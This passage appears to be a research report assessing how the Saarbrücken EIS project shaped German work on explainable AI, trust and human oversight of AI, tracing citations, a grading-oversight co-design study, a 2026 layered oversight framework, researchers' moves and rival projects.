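Baum argues that people can meaningfully trust AI much as they trust an organisation or institution, by crediting it with ability, integrity and benevolence. Some philosophers disagree, because they hold that only human-like agents can be trustworthy and that trusting a machine is therefore a mistake. Baum agrees with them that AI cannot be trustworthy in the way a person can.

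Hermanns and Baum both want trust to depend on what a system is actually like, though neither responds to the other. Hermanns discusses what engineers should aim for, and Baum discusses whether trust in a machine makes sense. Sesing-Wagenpfeil takes the same view from the legal side. He says psychologists in the project persuaded him that the law should aim for trust where a system deserves it, not for as much trust as possible.

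The disagreement also does not divide EIS from CPEC or DFKI. Hermanns supports his claim that explanations need not produce trust by citing a 2021 paper subtitled "Why to Engineer for Trustworthiness". Kästner, Langer, Speith and Sterz, all from EIS, are among its authors.

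## How far did EIS influence AI ethics research in Germany?

There is good evidence that other researchers use EIS's concepts, although many of them work abroad or belong to the same circle of co-authors. There is also fairly good evidence that EIS members carried the work to other universities. The evidence that institutions changed what they do because of EIS is weak.

### Who uses the 2021 model?

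The 2021 model of what explanations should achieve is the most cited of the EIS papers that Timo Speith co-wrote. It has 305 citations in Rankless' *Timo Speith*, a 2026 profile based on the scholarly index OpenAlex. Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, so the full number is higher. By the same count, Speith's 2022 review of ways to classify explanation methods has 172 citations, and the 2022 article on responsibility and reasons, the closest of the three to ethics, has 55.

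These totals don't show how many citations came from Germany or how many of the citing authors used the model, though some did. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method*, drew on its list of people's needs when they designed a questionnaire to help companies choose an explanation method. They worked at the University of Antwerp and the insurer AXA, so this is independent use, but not German. They also noted, as a gap, that Langer and colleagues offered only hypothetical scenarios for matching a need to a method.

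*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, adapts the model's table of desiderata and adopts one of its distinctions. A system satisfies a desideratum such as accuracy "substantially" if it is accurate. The "epistemic" side is whether a site manager can tell that it is accurate. An explanation may help the site manager tell this even if it leaves the system unchanged.

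Other uses are more limited. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) cites the model only for the point that users' needs differ. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) uses Speith's review to label the type of explanation it tested. Such labels are useful to the field, but using them doesn't require accepting EIS's arguments about society.

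*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023), which Speith co-wrote, applies a simplified version of the EIS model to computer hardware and credits a similar model to the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Some ideas that resemble the EIS model may therefore have come from elsewhere.

### Requirements engineering in Hannover

In Germany, EIS has most clearly influenced requirements engineering, especially at Leibniz University Hannover. The EIS paper *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) treats explainability as a quality that developers should specify in advance, like security. Rankless lists 64 citations for it.

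Speith then worked with two Hannover researchers. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) proposed a definition of explainability that leaves open which aspect of a system the explanation should help someone understand. The Volkswagen Foundation and the DFG helped fund the work. The three followed it with a longer journal article, *Explainable software systems* (2022).

A later Hannover team used the definition without an EIS co-author. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people about the three programs they had used most recently. They found 315 needs for explanation and sorted them into five categories. The largest category was how to operate the software. Fewer needs concerned why the software behaved as it did, the question most explainable-AI research tries to answer. People also wanted explanations from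 ordinary software without AI, which fits CPEC's broader notion of perspicuity.

EIS did influence the Hannover group, but the group did not get the subject from Saarbrücken alone. Droste and colleagues, who were funded by a separate DFG project called softXplain, cite the 2019 EIS paper alongside a 2020 article with almost the same title by Larissa Chazette and Kurt Schneider of Hannover. The two groups seem to have developed the topic together. Speith and Chazette were both involved in the first workshop on requirements engineering for explainable systems in 2021, and Speith was an organiser again in 2023, according to the conference profile *Timo Speith*.

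### The 2025 co-design study

The four conditions for effective oversight are newer than the 2021 model, and most of the detailed work that uses them involves people who helped write them. They came only partly from EIS, since CPEC and CERTAIN also contributed to the 2024 paper.

The conditions cover what an overseer needs but not how to provide it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out some of this for user interfaces. They ran four workshops, each with three computer scientists or psychologists who had experience of grading. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers marked by OpenAI's o4-mini model, about 15 seconds each.

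Most participants started regrading everything by hand, which they later called inefficient. They then suggested focusing on answers that had received no points or full points, or on students who might fail because of a grading mistake. One participant checked answers with full points and felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group tried to save students from failing unfairly and had a better experience than the others.

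In a second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. Two left out an "accept" button for individual tests, because it would tempt them to go back to grading each one. One of these two groups also added a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share strange answers. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations, which they compared with the four conditions:

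- Information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses improves **epistemic access**.
- Varied work and some freedom in how to do it help people stay attentive, which supports **self-control**.
- Meaningful work may encourage **fitting intentions**, though it won't stop somebody who wants to do harm.
- Overseers who can influence the result in ways that matter to them have **causal power**.

The study makes the conditions more concrete but does not test them, because the researchers did not measure whether any of the interfaces helped people catch more errors. It is also close to self-citation, since all five authors worked in Saarbrücken or Freiburg, CPEC funded part of the work, and Langer had co-written the conditions. A follow-up, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), ran for three months in participants' everyday jobs rather than in a workshop.

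### The 2026 oversight framework

A larger and more international group took up the conditions in 2026. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed a general framework from a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Saarland. They separate the task that an AI system helps with from the oversight of that task, and divide oversight into at least three layers. For a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the layers could work like this:

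| Layer | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist | Corrects the report on one patient |
| Systemic | A system designer | Notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the tool |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Orders retraining after reviewing patients' reports |

People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Gaube and colleagues connect monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal power. They ask whether overseers can get, notice and interpret the right information, and whether overseers can act and have a workable option.

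They also depart from the 2024 paper, in which Sterz and colleagues called oversight effective if the overseer met the four conditions. Under the new framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The conditions become a means to that end, and researchers have an outcome they could measure.

The group turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise shows that the template can reveal a design flaw, but not that using it reduces harm.

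The framework gives explanations a smaller role than EIS did. Gaube and colleagues think explanations may be necessary for effective oversight, but warn that they don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. They also concede that watching a system in real time may not be feasible when many AI agents interact. For such cases they suggest guardrails built in before deployment, and cite DFKI's GRACE as an example.

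Fifteen of the twenty authors have no listed post in EIS or CPEC, so by headcount this is mostly outside uptake. Of the other five, Langer, Baum and Hanwei Zhang had been in EIS, and Raimund Dachselt and Anna Maria Feit have leading roles in CPEC. But Langer was one of the three corresponding authors, so the conditions did not reach the group independently of EIS. Only two of the seven authors at German universities, Linda Onnasch in Berlin and Tim Schrills in Lübeck, came from outside EIS and CPEC. The framework is therefore better evidence of EIS's international reach than of its influence within Germany.

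*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), whose authors include Baum and Langer, applies the conditions to security and points out that a threat against an overseer could undermine self-control. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) cites the 2024 paper only in passing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) already cite the new framework.

### Where the people went

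Langer's move to Freiburg spread the work furthest, though the subject of his research programme there has shifted from explanation to oversight. He publishes on oversight with Sophie Kerstan and Richard Uth, neither of whom was on the EIS team. In 2024 he, Baum and Nadine Schlicker described monitoring an AI system as a problem of picking out signals of error, an approach that the 2026 framework adopts. He also has new funding from the Daimler and Benz Foundation for a project on technology in the justice system.

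Two EIS philosophers, Lena Kästner and Speith, took up posts at the University of Bayreuth. The EIS website announced Kästner's appointment in March 2022. In 2023, the two published a classification of what makes computer systems opaque. Speith also kept writing with people elsewhere, including Langer on how to evaluate explanations and Schneider on how explanations affect the experience of using software. He probably did the most to connect EIS to software engineering in Germany.

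Eva Schmidt was already in Dortmund when EIS began and is now a professor of theoretical philosophy there. TU Dortmund University's *Explainable Intelligent Systems* lists her chair as the project's contact. EIS gave Dortmund a share in a large AI project and, through Baum's doctorate, a link to DFKI. This presence has lasted, but it is weaker evidence that EIS's influence spread than a new research group would be.

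### Workshops, teaching and policy

EIS produced the workshop series Issues in XAI, which began in Saarbrücken in October 2019. The second workshop, on explanation in healthcare, was planned for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge but took place online in May 2021 because of the pandemic. Baum, Kästner and Schmidt had presented EIS at the Cambridge centre three months before the first workshop. The series is evidence that EIS could bring other universities into its discussions, but not that they changed their research as a result.

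"Ethics for Nerds" had a more visible effect on teaching, but EIS came out of this teaching, so the influence ran mainly from the course to the project. Baum lists a small seminar of that name with Hermanns in summer 2015, a year before the lecture course. The Stifterverband, a German association that funds education and science, named the course its university project of the month in January 2019, before EIS had its first grant, and project of the year in 2020. Baum and Sterz later taught computer ethics to law students in Saarbrücken, and Baum gave seminars on the ethics of technology at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg.

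In June 2019, Baum spoke to Germany's freedom of information commissioners about transparency in algorithmic decisions, a talk that Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Activities* lists as public outreach by the project. From 2020 to 2022, he was the permanent expert on digital ethics for the Saarland parliament's commission on digitalisation. Both gave him a chance to present the team's ideas to officials. Showing that he influenced policy would require more evidence, such as a recommendation or rule that can be traced to his advice. Saarland is also one of Germany's smallest states, so advising its parliament does not amount to shaping national policy.

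### The case against a large influence

Other German researchers started large projects on the same questions without any documented help from EIS. The biggest is "Constructing Explainability", a DFG research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. Paderborn University's *Collaborative Research Centre/Transregio (TRR) 318 "Constructing Explainability"* puts the centre's funding at about 14 million euros from July 2021 to June 2025, more than seven times the full EIS grant. The centre began only two months after that grant did, and a proposal of that size takes a long time to prepare.

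The 21 project leaders behind the Paderborn approach include linguists, sociologists, computer scientists and psychologists. They study how people and machines work out an explanation together, instead of the user just receiving information. EIS researchers also cared about who receives an explanation, but the Paderborn researchers put much more weight on the conversation itself.

The AITE project in Tübingen is even closer to EIS in content. Its three parts cover scientific standards for explanations, moral standards for explainable AI, and the connection between explanation and trust. It belongs to the University of Tübingen's ethics centre and machine learning cluster. EIS listed a planned talk by Kästner at a Tübingen workshop in 2021, but the talk's subject was computational models of mental disorders, and it does not connect EIS to AITE.

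Germany would therefore probably have had a good deal of philosophical and social research on explainable AI without EIS. Even much of the Saarbrücken work might have happened. Baum published on the ethics of software doping in 2016 and wrote with Schmidt and Maximilian Köhl about the trustworthiness of intelligent systems in 2017. Langer and Baum were writing about algorithms in hiring by 2018. CPEC, which had far more money, could also have supported some of the same people.

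It is also hard to credit the main grant with the team's best-known idea, because Explainable Intelligent Systems (2021) announced the 2021 model as a joint EIS paper on 13 April, less than three weeks before that grant began. The much smaller planning grant may have been better value. While it ran, the team presented its paper on software requirements, held a panel at three international conferences and started Issues in XAI.
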